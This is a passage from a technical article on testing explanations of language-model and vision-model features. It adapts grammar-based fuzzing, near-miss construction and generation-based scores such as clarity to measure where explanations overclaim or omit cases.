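The alternative is to limit the input's size. Claessen and Hughes give the generator a budget, halve it at each branching, and allow only the non-branching rule once the budget reaches zero. With a budget of 8, our grammar could branch at most four levels deep and produce at most 31 letters. Grammarinator limits both the depth of expansion and the number of text pieces. However, a generator with a depth limit can never produce a member that needs deeper expansion.

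The "don't stop" grammar is safer because its repeating rule, Ending → *really* Ending, leaves only one symbol to expand. Generation finishes as long as the probability of that rule is below 1. If the probability is one half, half of all phrases contain no "really", a quarter contain one and an eighth contain two.

### Which strings come up most often

Two grammars for the same language can produce the same strings at different rates. *Gramatron* (Srivastava and Payer, 2021) illustrates this with a fragment of the programming language PHP. In simplified form, a statement is either a function call or `return;`, and the function is either `rand` or `mt_rand`. If the generator gives each option equal odds at every step, half of the statements are `return;` and a quarter call each function.

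Gramatron rewrites the grammar so that every rule begins with literal text. The three statements then become alternatives of the same symbol, and each is chosen a third of the time. Gramatron converts the rewritten grammar into a finite automaton, a network of states that the generator walks through at random, adding text at each step. A finite automaton cannot represent unlimited nesting, so the user sets a maximum depth.

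Srivastava and Payer generated 100,000 inputs per trial for each of three language interpreters and measured the percentage of the interpreter's code branches that the inputs reached. Compared with choosing grammar rules at random, Gramatron raised this coverage from 2.9% to 3.7% for PHP, from 17% to 18.5% for the Ruby interpreter mruby, and from 8.4% to 8.8% for JavaScript. These modest gains came only from changing how the generator samples.

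A feature's measured precision depends on how many members come from each alternative, as with the clothing and "Ernest" feature, so the shape of the rules affects it. A tester who doesn't sample the alternatives separately should at least report the sampling weights with the result.

Another way to check a set of test inputs is rule coverage, the share of the grammar's rules that the generator used at least once. Random sampling can miss rare rules. If each string has a 1% chance of using a particular rule, the probability that none of 100 strings will use it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. A generator can fix this by tracking unused rules and choosing them first.

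However, tests can cover every rule in a grammar and still miss errors. "Don't really stop" and "can't stop" together use all five rules of the "don't stop" grammar. They would not reveal the error if a feature fires on both phrases but not on "can't really stop". Finding that error requires covering combinations of rules, and the number of combinations grows quickly with the size of the grammar.

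### Generating uncommon members

A tester may also want to concentrate on members unlike those that people have already examined. Pavese, Soremekun and colleagues (2018), in *Inputs from Hell Generating Uncommon Inputs from Common Samples*, do this by learning how often each rule occurs in sample files and then inverting the frequencies. If a symbol's alternatives occur *w*₁, *w*₂, … times, the new probability of alternative *i* is

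*p′ᵢ* = (1/*wᵢ*) / Σ*ⱼ*(1/*wⱼ*)

Inversion gives infinite weight to alternatives that never occur in the sample, so these alternatives share all the probability. In the paper's example, the sample is an arithmetic expression whose only digits are 1, 2 and 3, so the generator uses only the other seven digits, each with probability 1/7.

The technique was tested on 11 Java programs that read JSON, JavaScript or CSS files, with frequencies learned from five sample files per format. In each program, inputs from the inverted grammar ran between 6 and 25 methods (named blocks of code) that the sample files did not. The inverted grammar also produced short, valid pieces of JavaScript that crashed Mozilla's Rhino engine. The technique had little effect for CSS because the learned frequencies were almost equal, so inverting them changed very little.

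This seems well suited to feature explanations, which a language model usually writes from a few dozen excerpts. Suppose the excerpts for our feature contain "don't stop" six times, "can't stop" four times, and no "really". Inversion gives "don't" a probability of 0.4, "can't" 0.6, and the "really" rule 1, so the generator adds "really" forever. To prevent this, Pavese and colleagues set a threshold on the number of expansions, after which the generator always takes the shortest way to finish. With a threshold of four, a typical result is "can't really really stop". The explanation covers this phrase, but the excerpts don't show whether the feature fires on it.

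Adjusting the rules one at a time cannot capture how they depend on each other. In the database language SQL, for example, a query is more likely to have a HAVING clause if it has a GROUP BY clause. *ExplainFuzz* (Baiget, Maene and colleagues, 2026) converts the grammar into a probabilistic circuit, a network of sums and products that can represent such dependencies, and trains it on example inputs. A tester can also require every sample to contain a particular element. The method triggered 63% of known bugs for SQL and 100% for XML, compared with 35% and 10% for Grammarinator. English phrases have many such dependencies too. A grammar with separate lists of verbs and objects can combine "drink" with "furniture", and if a feature does not activate on the result, the odd phrasing may be the reason.

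### Generating strings outside the grammar

Programs should also reject input that they are not meant to accept. Checking this is called negative testing, and one way to do it is to change a rule of the grammar and generate strings from the altered version. The altered grammar can still produce valid strings, though. Here are three changes to the "don't stop" grammar:

| Change | Example | Is the result outside the original language? |
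|---|---|---|
| Remove Negation from the first rule | "really stop" | Always |
| Replace *don't* with *won't* | "won't stop" | Only when the generator picks *won't*, since "can't stop" is still possible |
| Add two *really*s at a time instead of one | "don't really really stop" | Never |

In the last row, keeping only the strings that used the altered rule would not help, because the original grammar can also produce all of them.

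As with near-misses, the reliable solution is to run a recogniser for the original grammar on every generated string and discard the strings it accepts. Standard parsing algorithms can check a string against any context-free grammar in time that grows at most with the cube of the string's length.

A tester can sometimes establish at once that every string from an altered grammar is outside the original language. For example, every phrase in the original language contains "don't" or "can't", and the grammar in the first row can't generate either word. If the original grammar is simple enough to convert into a finite automaton, as this one is, a program can swap the automaton's accepting and rejecting states to get the exact set of strings outside the original language. It can then keep only the strings from the altered grammar that are in this set. But no algorithm can decide for every pair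 of context-free grammars whether they have a string in common, so in general the tester has to check strings individually.

### Alhazen: learning when a program fails

The techniques so far test a description that someone has already written. Kampmann, Havrikov and colleagues (2020), in *When Does My Program Do This?*, built a system called Alhazen that writes its own description of when a program fails, tests it on new inputs and revises it. Their simplest example is a calculator that returns 2 for `sqrt(4)` but hangs on `sqrt(-900)`. The system works in a loop:

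1. It parses each input with the program's input grammar and records simple properties, such as which rules the input uses, how long each part is, and the largest number in it.
2. It trains a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about these properties, to predict which inputs fail.
3. For each path through the tree, it generates new inputs that meet all the conditions on the path, and others that reverse some or all of them.
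4. It runs the program on the new inputs, adds the results to its data and returns to step 2.

Alhazen's first rule, learned from the two initial inputs, was that the calculator fails whenever the number is −445.5 or less. By that rule `cos(-446.5)` should fail, but it worked, so Alhazen lowered the threshold to −673.25. After 29 rounds it had correctly learned that the calculator fails only when the function is `sqrt` and the number is at most 0. Alhazen can correct its rules this way because it also tests inputs that reverse their conditions. From the final tree, it would generate `cos(-5)`, `sqrt(5)` and `cos(5)` as well as `sqrt(-5)`.

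The "at most 0" in the answer is less certain than it looks, because no generated input could have tested whether `sqrt(0)` fails. The example's grammar requires every number to start with a digit from 1 to 9, so it can't produce 0 or anything else between −1 and 1.

Kampmann and colleagues evaluated Alhazen on 25 bugs, one in the calculator and the rest in real software, including the command-line tools `grep` and `find` and several programs that process JavaScript. They allowed up to 40 rounds per bug and ran everything twice. On separately generated inputs, half of which triggered the bug, the trees classified 92% correctly, and 95% of the inputs that the trees predicted would fail did fail.

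The results were worse when Alhazen generated inputs from its own final trees. Only 68.5% of the inputs that should have failed did so, and for three bugs it produced no failing inputs. Overall accuracy was still about 92%, but this is misleading because most of the inputs should have passed, and did. For one bug in Google's Closure compiler, accuracy was 95.5% even though only 16.7% of the inputs that should have failed did so.

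The 68.5% is the closest equivalent to the precision of a feature explanation on generated members. It may be lower than the 95% partly because Kampmann and colleagues sampled the separate inputs with extra weight on the grammar choices found in the original failing input. A description can be accurate on inputs like the ones that prompted it and still be wrong about many others it covers.

Most of the failures they discuss came from conditions that Alhazen couldn't express. One `grep` bug occurs when a search pattern matches the text, but Alhazen has no property for matching, and its accuracy on this bug was only 66%. Another bug affects every character whose lower-case form takes fewer bytes than its upper-case form. Alhazen's tree checked for only one of these characters, the Turkish dotted capital İ, and added two length conditions that fit the data by coincidence. The trees were also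 fairly large, averaging about 20 nodes, although they used less than 5% of the grammar's symbols and alternatives.

### What Alhazen's successors changed

Alhazen compares each property with a fixed value, so it can't express a relationship between two parts of an input. The Heartbleed security flaw, which affected many web servers between 2012 and 2014, depended on such a relationship. A client could send the five letters "Hello", claim that the message was 4,000 bytes long, and receive 3,995 bytes of the server's private memory in reply.

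Eberlein, Smytzek and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Debugging*, describe Avicenna, which can learn such relationships. It first estimates which parts of the input matter most to the failure, then looks for logical formulas about those parts. To test a formula, it generates some inputs that satisfy it and others that satisfy its negation. In the Heartbleed example, an initial guess might be that the message has more than six characters. Within three rounds, Avicenna arrived at the correct condition:

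int(⟨length⟩) > len(⟨payload⟩)

In other words, the stated length is greater than the actual length. On 24 bugs, Avicenna's descriptions were one-eighth as long as Alhazen's, with similar precision and higher recall. Some language-model features may also need conditions that compare two parts of the text. For example, a list of names can't describe a feature that fires when a name appears for the second time, because the feature depends on two parts of the text being the same.

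Other researchers have changed the kind of data the system learns from. Jodat, Chandar and colleagues (2023), in *Test Generation Strategies for Building Failure Models and Explaining Spurious Failures*, use numeric inputs and tests that can measure how badly a program fails, not only whether it fails. Their best method averaged 83% accuracy and significantly outperformed a version of Alhazen adapted to numeric inputs. *How Execution Features Relate to Failures* (2025) trains a decision tree on what the program does during each run, such as which functions it executes, instead of on parts of the input.

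Jodat and colleagues were particularly interested in failures that are not caused by bugs in the program. They tested an autopilot that should reach a given altitude within 500 seconds. It failed whenever the throttle was almost closed and the nose pointed steeply down for the first 300 seconds, because no aircraft could climb under those conditions. The test was missing an assumption about how the pilot would fly.

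### The property for a feature

For a feature, the property to test is the if-and-only-if claim from the previous section, with a firing threshold *θ* in place of zero:

*F*(*x*) > *θ* if and only if *x* is a member,

where *F*(*x*) is the feature's highest activation on the input *x*. Every counterexample is either an overclaim or an omission, and the tester can shrink it as long as the shrunken text stays on the same side of the grammar. No published study seems to have applied the full combination of grammar sampling, grammar-derived near-misses and live activations to feature explanations, so this is a proposal built from methods that work on software.

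In some ways a feature is easier to test than a program. Claessen and Hughes point out that a function is much simpler to test when its result depends only on its input, and a feature's activation essentially depends only on the text. A language model also doesn't reject malformed input, so every string gives a result. The drawback is that nothing like a syntax error warns the tester when the input is nonsense.

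If a program crashes on a file that fits its input grammar, engineers normally blame the program, because the grammar defines what the program should accept. The main difference with feature explanations is that when a feature doesn't activate on a phrase that fits its explanation, the tester corrects the explanation rather than blaming the model, because the explanation is supposed to describe what the model does.

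An explanation is therefore more like Alhazen's decision tree than like its input grammar. Alhazen uses the input grammar to define all possible inputs, and tests the tree's predictions about which of them cause a failure. It can therefore also generate inputs that should not cause one. A grammar for "don't stop" can generate inputs that match the explanation, but it doesn't define the rest of English, and no complete grammar of English exists. Random sentences are a poor substitute because most features are inactive on almost all of them, whether or not the explanation is right.

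## What do inputs sampled from an explanation show?

An explanation overclaims when it covers an input on which the feature doesn't fire, so sampling inputs that it covers measures its precision directly. Researchers have done this since 2023, but with inputs written by language models rather than generated from a grammar. Explanations usually do much worse on these tests than on tests that use existing text.

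### Why existing text hides overclaims

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* explains the difference with a simple case. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000", but its explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". OpenAI's 2023 score used ten excerpts per neuron, the five that activated it most strongly and five random ones. The strong excerpts contain "2000", as the explanation predicts, so the error will normally show up only if a random excerpt contains "2001". If a share *n* of all excerpts contain it, the probability of this is

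1 − (1 − *n*)⁵ ≈ 5*n*

If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", the probability is about 0.5%, so an explanation that is wrong about half of what it covers would almost always get a perfect score. It would take 693 random excerpts to have an even chance of including at least one with "2001". With 100, the number Paulo and colleagues used to compare ways of writing explanations, the chance is about 10%, and one mistake would lower balanced accuracy by only 0.005.

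A tester who samples from the explanation would put "2001" in about half of the texts and measure a precision of about 0.5.

Random excerpts are equally poor tests of claims about context. Paulo and colleagues point out that most features are active in less than 0.1% of the text, and that random excerpts where a feature is inactive rarely contain the token it responds to. These excerpts therefore can't show whether a feature fires on every "stop" or only on "stop" after "don't".

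### The 2023 test of GPT-2 neurons

The same 2023 paper sampled inputs from real explanations. It used 300 GPT-2 XL neurons whose GPT-4 explanations had scored at least 0.8, which put them in the top 0.6%. For precision, the researchers ran each neuron on the GPT-3.5 sentences described earlier, 20 per explanation. For recall, they searched a large corpus for token sequences that activated the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether each one fit the explanation. Any activation above zero counted as firing.

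Precision averaged 0.64, recall 0.50 and the F1 score 0.56. Explanations paired with random neurons had an F1 score of 0.00, so GPT-4's explanations contained real information. But more than a third of the phrases that fit them did not activate the neuron, and a stricter firing threshold could only have lowered the precision.

The correlation between F1 and the original score was −0.1. It was weak partly because the selected scores all lay between 0.8 and 1, and a narrow range tends to weaken correlations. Still, a higher score within that range did not indicate a better explanation.

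Some overclaims are hard to guess from the explanation. A neuron explained as "color-related words" fired on "violet" and "pink" but not on "magenta". One explained as four-digit years fired on "1959" but not on "2003", and one explained as the names of mathematicians, scientists and artists fired on "Einstein" but not on "Stephen Hawking". Precision was higher for explanations about the form of a word, such as its spelling (0.78), than for the rest (0.62).

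In one case, the overclaims showed what the explanation was missing. A neuron with the explanation "days of the week" did not fire for days without the word "on" before them. It also fired for "Google" and "Facebook" when they followed "on". The test could detect this because the generated sentences put the days in different contexts.

These results are for explanations that GPT-4 wrote in 2023 for single neurons, which often respond to several unrelated things. Researchers have since run similar tests on SAE features, using explanations from newer models.

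### Generation scoring and clarity

In 2024 EleutherAI described generation scoring, in which a language model reads an explanation and writes ten texts that should activate the feature. The score is the number of texts that activate it. EleutherAI tried this on 300 explanations of SAE features from GPT-2 and found that a significant fraction produced no activating text. Either the model wrote poor texts or the explanations left out context that the features need, and it is impossible to tell which from the score. Paulo and colleagues' 2025 paper introduced five other scores, none of which tests a feature on text written from its explanation.

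Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, developed the idea into clarity, the score that Boggust and colleagues later used for semantic regexes. Its formula is

clarity = | 2 · Σ*g* Σ*r* 1[*g* > *r*] / (*G* · *R*) − 1 |

Here *g* runs over the activations on the *G* generated texts and *r* over those on the *R* random ones, and 1[*g* > *r*] is 1 if *g* is larger and 0 otherwise. The fraction is the share of pairs in which the generated text activates the feature more strongly. If the description is useless, this happens in about half the pairs and clarity is 0. If it happens in every pair, clarity is 1. Because of the absolute value, neurons that signal a concept with unusually low activations can also score high.

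SAE features are exactly zero on most texts, so the printed formula needs an added rule that counts ties as half. Without this rule, a feature that never fired would get |0 − 1| = 1.

With that correction, clarity is closely related to precision. Suppose that a share *p* of the generated texts activate the feature and none of the random ones do. The generated text wins every pair in which it activates the feature and ties the rest, so the fraction is *p* + (1 − *p*)/2, and clarity is

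2 · (*p* + (1 − *p*)/2) − 1 = *p*

For a feature that almost never fires on random text, clarity is therefore roughly the explanation's precision with a firing threshold of zero.

Puri and colleagues illustrate what this test can detect with a feature that responds to the expression "under someone's belt" but has the description "belt". The description does well on existing text because the texts that strongly activate the feature do contain "belt". It gets a low clarity score because a model asked to write about belts mostly writes about the clothing item rather than using the expression.

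This pattern was common among the descriptions on Neuronpedia. Puri and colleagues tested 1,000 random features from one layer of each of two SAEs for Gemma-2-2B. They also calculated responsiveness, which applies the same formula to existing texts after a language model has judged which ones express the concept:

| SAE size | Clarity (generated texts) | Responsiveness (existing texts) |
|---|---|---|
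| 16,000 features | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| 65,000 features | 0.29 | 0.64 |

If random texts rarely activate these features, a clarity of 0.29 means only about 29% of the texts written from an average description activated the feature. The larger SAE has a much lower clarity but almost the same responsiveness. Puri and colleagues suggest that a larger SAE splits concepts more finely, which makes the exact concept harder to put into words. A slightly too broad description still fits the existing examples but leads to new ones that don't activate the feature.

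Better descriptions help. Puri and colleagues' own method raised clarity to 0.57 on the smaller SAE and 0.46 on the larger one.

Clarity does not detect omissions. Boggust and colleagues note that descriptions slightly narrower than the feature still get high clarity scores. The first section's explanation, "*stop* after *don't*", could get a clarity of 1 despite missing "can't stop", because no text written from it would contain that phrase.

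### The same test with pictures

*CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) tests explanations of neurons in vision models. A text-to-image model generates pictures from the explanation, and the tester compares the neuron's activations on them with its activations on ordinary photographs. One of the paper's two scores, the AUC, is the share of pairs of one generated picture and one photograph in which the generated picture activates the neuron more strongly, so clarity is a rescaled AUC. The other score is the difference between the two average activations, divided by the standard deviation of the activations on the photographs.

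Kopf and colleagues checked their test on the output neurons of image classifiers, which each have a known correct label, such as "coffee mug". With the correct labels, the average AUC was 0.98 or 0.99 for all four classifiers, and with random labels it was between 0.44 and 0.49. The neurons also responded similarly to generated pictures and photographs of the same thing, though slightly more strongly to the generated pictures. This is good evidence that the test works for concrete objects. Researchers can't run the same check on most language-model features, because nobody knows the right explanation in advance.

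Abstract explanations are harder to test this way. Kopf and colleagues compared three methods for explaining neurons on six models. One method, MILAN, had an average AUC between 0.44 and 0.65, close to guessing, while the other two scored between 0.73 and 0.96. MILAN's explanations tend to be phrases like "white areas", "similar patterns" or even "nothing", which an image generator can't draw reliably, so some of them may be better than their scores indicate. Kopf and colleagues reply that difficulty with abstract concepts is also a weakness of the explanation, because people should be able to understand it. That is reasonable for "nothing", but less so for "white areas", which people can easily understand.

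CoSy remains in use. *LINE* (2026), a newer method for explaining vision neurons, uses it as a benchmark.

### Is the explanation wrong, or is the feature unreliable?

An SAE feature can fail to fire on text written from its explanation even when the explanation is right, though people usually conclude that the explanation is wrong. An SAE only approximates what the model computes, and a feature can miss inputs that clearly belong with its other examples. One known cause is absorption where, for example, a mathematics feature doesn't fire on text about algebra because a more specific algebra feature fires instead.

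The test by Tian and colleagues, described in the first section, separates these possibilities because it generates texts without using the explanation. For each feature, GPT-4.1-mini wrote ten new texts from 15 short excerpts that activated the feature. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that also activated it. Some features with high-scoring explanations had low sensitivity.

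Poor text generation does not seem to explain why some generated texts fail to activate a feature. In a blind test, people compared new texts with a feature's examples. They rated 79% of the 62 generated texts that had failed to activate the feature as "indistinguishable" from the examples, compared with 83% of real activating texts. They rated only one of the failed texts "unrelated".

In most cases, though, sensitivity is high. For Gemma-2-2B, it averaged between 0.92 and 0.94 in SAEs with 65,000 features and between 0.85 and 0.87 in SAEs with a million. These figures probably overstate sensitivity, because Tian and colleagues excluded rare features and those that often failed to fire on shortened versions of their own examples. These filters removed 51% of the features in the smaller SAEs and 79% in the largest.

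Texts written from descriptions do much worse than this, which suggests that the descriptions cause most of the failures. The comparison is loose because the studies used different features and filters. But Tian and colleagues also found in early trials that adding an automated description to the examples made the generated texts less likely to activate the feature. They attribute this to the descriptions being too general.

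A tester can try a feature on texts written from its explanation and on texts written from its examples. If the feature fires only on the texts written from its examples, the explanation is probably wrong. If it fires on neither set, rewording the explanation may not help, because the feature may be unreliable or may depend on something the human judges didn't notice, such as how a word splits into tokens.

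### Explanations whose texts never activate the feature

*SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows how often recent explanations fail. GPT-5.4 mini wrote ten sentences for each explanation. A sentence counted as a success if it activated the feature to more than half of the feature's highest recorded activation. Each figure below is the average success rate for 300 features. SAEExplainer is also the name of a model that He and colleagues trained to write explanations, using activations on generated texts as feedback.

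| Who wrote the explanation | Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | Llama-3.1-8B, layer 15 | Gemma-2-27B, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (Neuronpedia's default) | 21% | 34% | 16% |
| GPT-5 | 39% | 54% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40% | 56% | 19% |
| SAEExplainer | 46% | 58% | 27% |

The threshold is strict, so some of the sentences counted as failures did activate the feature, but only weakly. But the default explanations also did poorly on a much easier test, which compares five texts written to fit the explanation with five on unrelated subjects. An explanation passes if the first five have the higher average activation, so a single weak activation can be enough. The default explanations passed for 63% of features in the first column, 49% in the second and 38% in the third.

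Two of the failures look like the "belt" case. GPT-5 explained one Llama feature as "third-person singular present-tense verbs ending in '-s'". A sentence about an analyst who "checks" figures and "signs" a report had an activation of 0. According to SAEExplainer, the feature responds to film titles containing the word "Hates", and a sentence listing several such titles had an activation of 12.44, about four times the highest on record. "Hates" is a verb of the kind GPT-5 described, so GPT-5's explanation would fit the feature's strongest examples but be wrong about nearly all the other verbs it covers.

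The other example is a Gemma feature that Neuronpedia explained as code "related to web development or programming instructions". The feature had an activation of 0 on a sentence about an HTML template. SAEExplainer's explanation lists the Dart programming language, two of its code libraries and three terms used in Dart code. On a text that used nearly all of these, the activation reached 135.54, compared with a previous record of 80.59. This shows that at least part of the explanation is right, but not which part, since one of those terms alone might have been enough to cause the high activation.

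Narrowing an explanation can raise its score dramatically. One feature went from 0 to 10 successful sentences out of ten over three versions:

- "references to naval ships and their specifications" (0 of 10)
- "references to shipbuilding and naval history, particularly related to ship classes and their fates" (8 of 10)
- a version about building and commissioning ships, particularly for the Royal Navy, including cancellations and what became of the ships (10 of 10)

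The last version may be the most accurate, but the score would be just as high if the feature also fired on American or Japanese ships. He et al. acknowledge that selecting explanations for high activation tends to narrow their meaning. Some evidence suggests that SAEExplainer's explanations are not merely narrow. Three people used them to choose which of two similar texts activated a feature, and were right for an average of 43.7 out of 50 features, compared with 40.7 for Claude's explanations, 31 for Neuronpedia's defaults and 25 expected from guessing.

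### The branches that a language model leaves out

All of these tests let a language model decide which members to write. EleutherAI identified the main problem with this in 2024, using a version of the "stop" feature that fires after "don't" or "won't". Given the broad explanation "the word *stop*", a model might write only sentences containing "don't stop". These would all activate the feature, so the explanation would get a perfect score even though it wrongly covers "bus stop". The test would also provide no evidence about "won't stop".

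Language models tend to cover the groups that an explanation names. When the 2023 study asked GPT-3.5 for 20 words "expressing appreciation, importance, or overlooking", the model listed five for appreciation, ten for importance (with "crucial" twice) and five for overlooking. Groups that the wording only implies are easier to miss. A model given the earlier example `[:field musician:]` could easily list ten famous names and never test "guitarist", a word the explanation wrongly covers. Boggust and colleagues suggest `[:field musician.name:]` as a more exact version, but someone has to notice the problem before making that correction.

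People have the same difficulty. Boggust and colleagues asked 24 AI experts to write phrases that would activate various features. One feature responds to days of the week within full sentences. Two descriptions of it cover much the same days but led the experts to test different things. Many of those who saw `[:field days of the week:]` wrote only a single word, such as "Monday", which activated the feature slightly. Those who saw "days of the week indicating specific events" wrote longer phrases, which activated it more.

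Generated texts also repeat one another more than corpus texts do. Tian and colleagues compared pairs of texts for the same feature and found that 27.9% of generated pairs shared a run of at least two tokens ending where the feature should fire, compared with 18.0% of corpus pairs. They had already chosen to request all ten texts at once because separate requests gave less variety.

Instructions don't reliably solve this. The prompt for the ten-sentence test by He and colleagues asks for variations of the pattern, but the score doesn't depend on whether the sentences vary. Their prompt for the easier test tells the model that "you don't have to include all groups" and asks it to choose examples it is confident about. That suits a test of whether an explanation is ever right, but it steers the model away from the members most likely to be overclaims.

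A grammar makes the groups explicit, so a program can make sure that the test includes each one. Suppose that a feature fires on "stop" after "don't" and "can't" only, and that its explanation is "*stop* after a negation". With invented numbers, the two kinds of test might go like this:

| Negation | Language model's texts that fire | Grammar's texts that fire |
|---|---|---|
| *don't* | 7 of 7 | 5 of 5 |
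| *can't* | 3 of 3 | 5 of 5 |
| *won't* | none written | 0 of 5 |
| *shouldn't* | none written | 0 of 5 |
| Measured precision | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The language model's result is not unusual. If it used "won't" in 5% of its texts, it would leave the word out of a set of ten about 60% of the time. The grammar's 0.50 still depends on the sampling weights, but its separate results show which part of the explanation is wrong.

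EleutherAI used a simple version of this approach to test whether features respond to particular tokens regardless of context. For each feature whose stronger activations involved at most 20 different tokens, a program built the test inputs without a language model. It placed each of those tokens among 19 random ones, twice, and measured how often the feature still fired. Many features in the early layers of GPT-2 did not depend on context.

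However, the inputs cover only what the grammar can produce. With a colour rule that lists "pink" and "violet" but not "magenta", the test would have missed the overclaim that GPT-3.5 found in 2023. A sensible compromise is for a language model to suggest as many words as possible for each rule and for a program to choose among them.

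## What do inputs that just miss the explanation show?

Inputs that an explanation covers can reveal its overclaims, but finding its omissions requires inputs that it excludes. Near-misses are especially useful because each one differs from a covered input by one small, known change. For the explanation "fires on 'stop' after 'don't'", the input "please stop" is a near-miss. If the feature fires on it, the explanation has an omission, and the tester knows that the requirement for "don't" caused it.

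The idea comes from Patrick Winston, a computer scientist at MIT, whose 1970 doctoral thesis described a program that learned concepts from structures made of toy blocks. To teach it what an arch is, Winston gave it an arch and then some structures that failed to be arches for a single reason. In one, the only important difference was that the two upright blocks touched, so the program could conclude that the uprights must not touch. A random heap of blocks differs from an arch in so many ways that the program could not have identified which ones mattered.

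Researchers also use near-misses to test language models. In 2020 Matt Gardner and colleagues proposed contrast sets, which experts make by editing test examples slightly so that the correct answer changes. Changing a few words can turn a positive film review into a negative one, and a model that relied on a superficial cue will often give the same answer as before. People decide the correct answers in a contrast set, whereas a feature explanation is checked against what the feature does.

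### Why random text makes vague explanations look precise

One feature that Boggust and colleagues studied fires on times followed by "p.m.". It could be explained exactly, as "a time followed by *p.m.*", or vaguely, as "text about schedules". Both explanations correctly predict that the feature won't fire on a random excerpt about volcanoes, so the vague one gets as much credit as the exact one.

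The sentence "The shop opens at 7 a.m." just misses the exact explanation but fits the vague one. If the feature doesn't fire on it, the exact explanation is right about this sentence and the vague one is too broad.

Random text also can't show which parts of an explanation are necessary. The excerpt about volcanoes has no time, no "p.m." and nothing about schedules, so any of these absences could explain why the feature doesn't activate. A near-miss leaves out only one part, so it can be used to test whether that part is necessary.

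### Changing one part at a time

An explanation in a formal notation makes near-misses easy to construct, because its parts are already separate. Suppose that someone explains the "p.m." feature with the semantic regex `@{:context sport:}([:field time:][:symbol p.m.:])`, which covers a time followed by "p.m." in text about sport. One member is "The match starts at 7 p.m." A tester can change it in five ways:

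| Change | Near-miss | What the explanation gets wrong if the feature fires |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the symbol | "The match starts at 7 a.m." | The word doesn't have to be "p.m." |
| Move to a neighbouring field | "The match starts Friday p.m." | The first part doesn't have to be a time |
| Remove the context | "The sale starts at 7 p.m." | The text doesn't have to be about sport |
| Reverse the order | "The match starts at p.m. 7" | "p.m." doesn't have to come second |
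| Drop a part | "The match starts at 7" | Nothing has to follow the time |

A near-miss gives stronger evidence when the feature fires on it than when it doesn't. If the feature fires on "7 a.m.", the explanation is definitely wrong to require "p.m.". If it doesn't, the tester has ruled out only one alternative, and the feature might still fire on "7 o'clock", so it makes sense to try several replacements for each part, in several sentences. Four replacements for each of the three parts in five sentences would require only 60 short texts.

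The simplest change to an input is to swap one word, and researchers have used features to choose which word to swap. In *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* (2021), a program replaced a word that raised one of a sentiment classifier's features with a word that lowered the same feature. This flipped the classifier's prediction 73.1% of the time. A test of an explanation would measure the change in the feature itself instead of the prediction.

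Moving to a neighbouring field requires deciding where the original field ends. "Friday p.m." is a near-miss only if `[:field time:]` means times of day. If the field also includes days of the week, "Friday p.m." matches the explanation and the feature should fire on it.

A context often depends on several words, so removing it may require a larger edit. Boggust and colleagues designed a survey whose sample explanation covers durations in text about prison sentences. The text "spent four years behind bars" fits this explanation, and its near-miss is "spent four years living in California". The near-miss keeps the duration but replaces the two words that indicated prison with three new ones.

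Reversing the word order often produces odd English. If the feature doesn't fire on "p.m. 7", the reason may be the order or just that the phrase is unusual. The test works better when both orders are normal English. For example, the tester can use "to expect" for a feature that fires on "expected to".

A tester can make a near-miss by dropping part of a phrase, without choosing a replacement. But if that part is optional, the shorter phrase still fits the explanation, so the tester should check every intended near-miss with a recogniser, as with altered grammars.

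### When two near-misses fire

If the feature fires on a near-miss, it is tempting to delete the part that the tester changed. This can go wrong when two parts can substitute for each other. Suppose that the "p.m." feature actually fires on any time in text about sport, and elsewhere only on times followed by "p.m.". It would respond to four sentences like this:

| | Followed by "p.m." | Followed by "a.m." |
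|---|---|---|
| About sport | "The match starts at 7 p.m." fires | "The match starts at 7 a.m." fires |
| Not about sport | "The sale starts at 7 p.m." fires | "The sale starts at 7 a.m." is silent |

The explanation misses two cases, one because it requires "p.m." and one because it requires sport. Deleting both requirements would leave "any time of day", which wrongly covers the last sentence. The feature requires a time and at least one of "p.m." or sport.

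Detecting this requires a text that changes both parts at once. An explanation with *k* parts has *k*(*k* − 1)/2 pairs of parts, or 3 pairs for three parts and 45 for ten. Testing every pair is practical for most semantic regexes, but it is probably enough to test the pairs where the feature fired when each part was changed alone.

### Near-misses from existing text

A tester can look for existing texts that resemble a feature's examples but don't activate it, instead of constructing near-misses. Machine-learning researchers call these texts hard negatives. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi chose sentences by their similarity to the examples and found that these sentences falsify explanations more effectively and expose biases in existing methods of explaining features.

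*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* uses similarity between features instead. Its harder set, mentioned in the first section, contains excerpts that don't activate the tested feature but do activate another feature with a similar direction. A judge model used the description to estimate how likely each excerpt was to activate the tested feature. The score was the AUC of these estimates, where 0.5 is chance.

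The paper tested 100 randomly chosen features from each of eight models, using two combinations of explainer and judge. On standard SAEs, the 16 scores ranged from 0.70 to 0.83 when the silent excerpts were random, and from 0.64 to 0.71 when they were more similar to the activating ones. All 16 scores fell, and their average dropped from 0.77 to 0.68, a loss of about a third of the judge's advantage over guessing.

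This suggests that many of the descriptions were too vague to exclude related texts. Some of the drop may come from the judge, since small differences are harder to judge even with a perfect description. Running the model on texts built from the description would avoid this problem, because the feature's activation would determine the result.

Hard negatives resemble near-misses, but they can reveal overclaims and not omissions, because researchers choose them from texts on which the feature doesn't activate. A tester chooses near-misses because the explanation excludes them, without knowing whether the feature will activate, so they can reveal omissions. Hard negatives are also existing texts, which differ from the feature's examples in many ways at once, so an error on one doesn't show which part of the explanation is wrong.

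Existing text has the advantage that people wrote it, so it has no phrases like "p.m. 7". A tester could keep this advantage by collecting similar sentences without first checking whether they activate the feature. A recogniser would then pick out the sentences that the explanation excludes, and any of these that activated the feature would be a case the explanation omits.

### Near-misses written by experts

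The 24 experts in the study described in the previous section also wrote near-misses. Boggust and colleagues wanted to find out which kind of description helps people understand a feature better, and someone who understands a feature should be able to write both phrases that activate it and similar phrases that don't.

The researchers chose 12 features of GPT-2 Small by hand. Each had both an English description and a semantic regex that scored above 75% on detection, and they checked that both were accurate. Each expert received English descriptions of three features and semantic regexes for three others. For each description, the expert wrote three phrases that should activate the feature and one that "almost matches the description but doesn't". A few experts left some answers blank, so the study collected 425 activating phrases and 143 near-misses.

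The score for each description was

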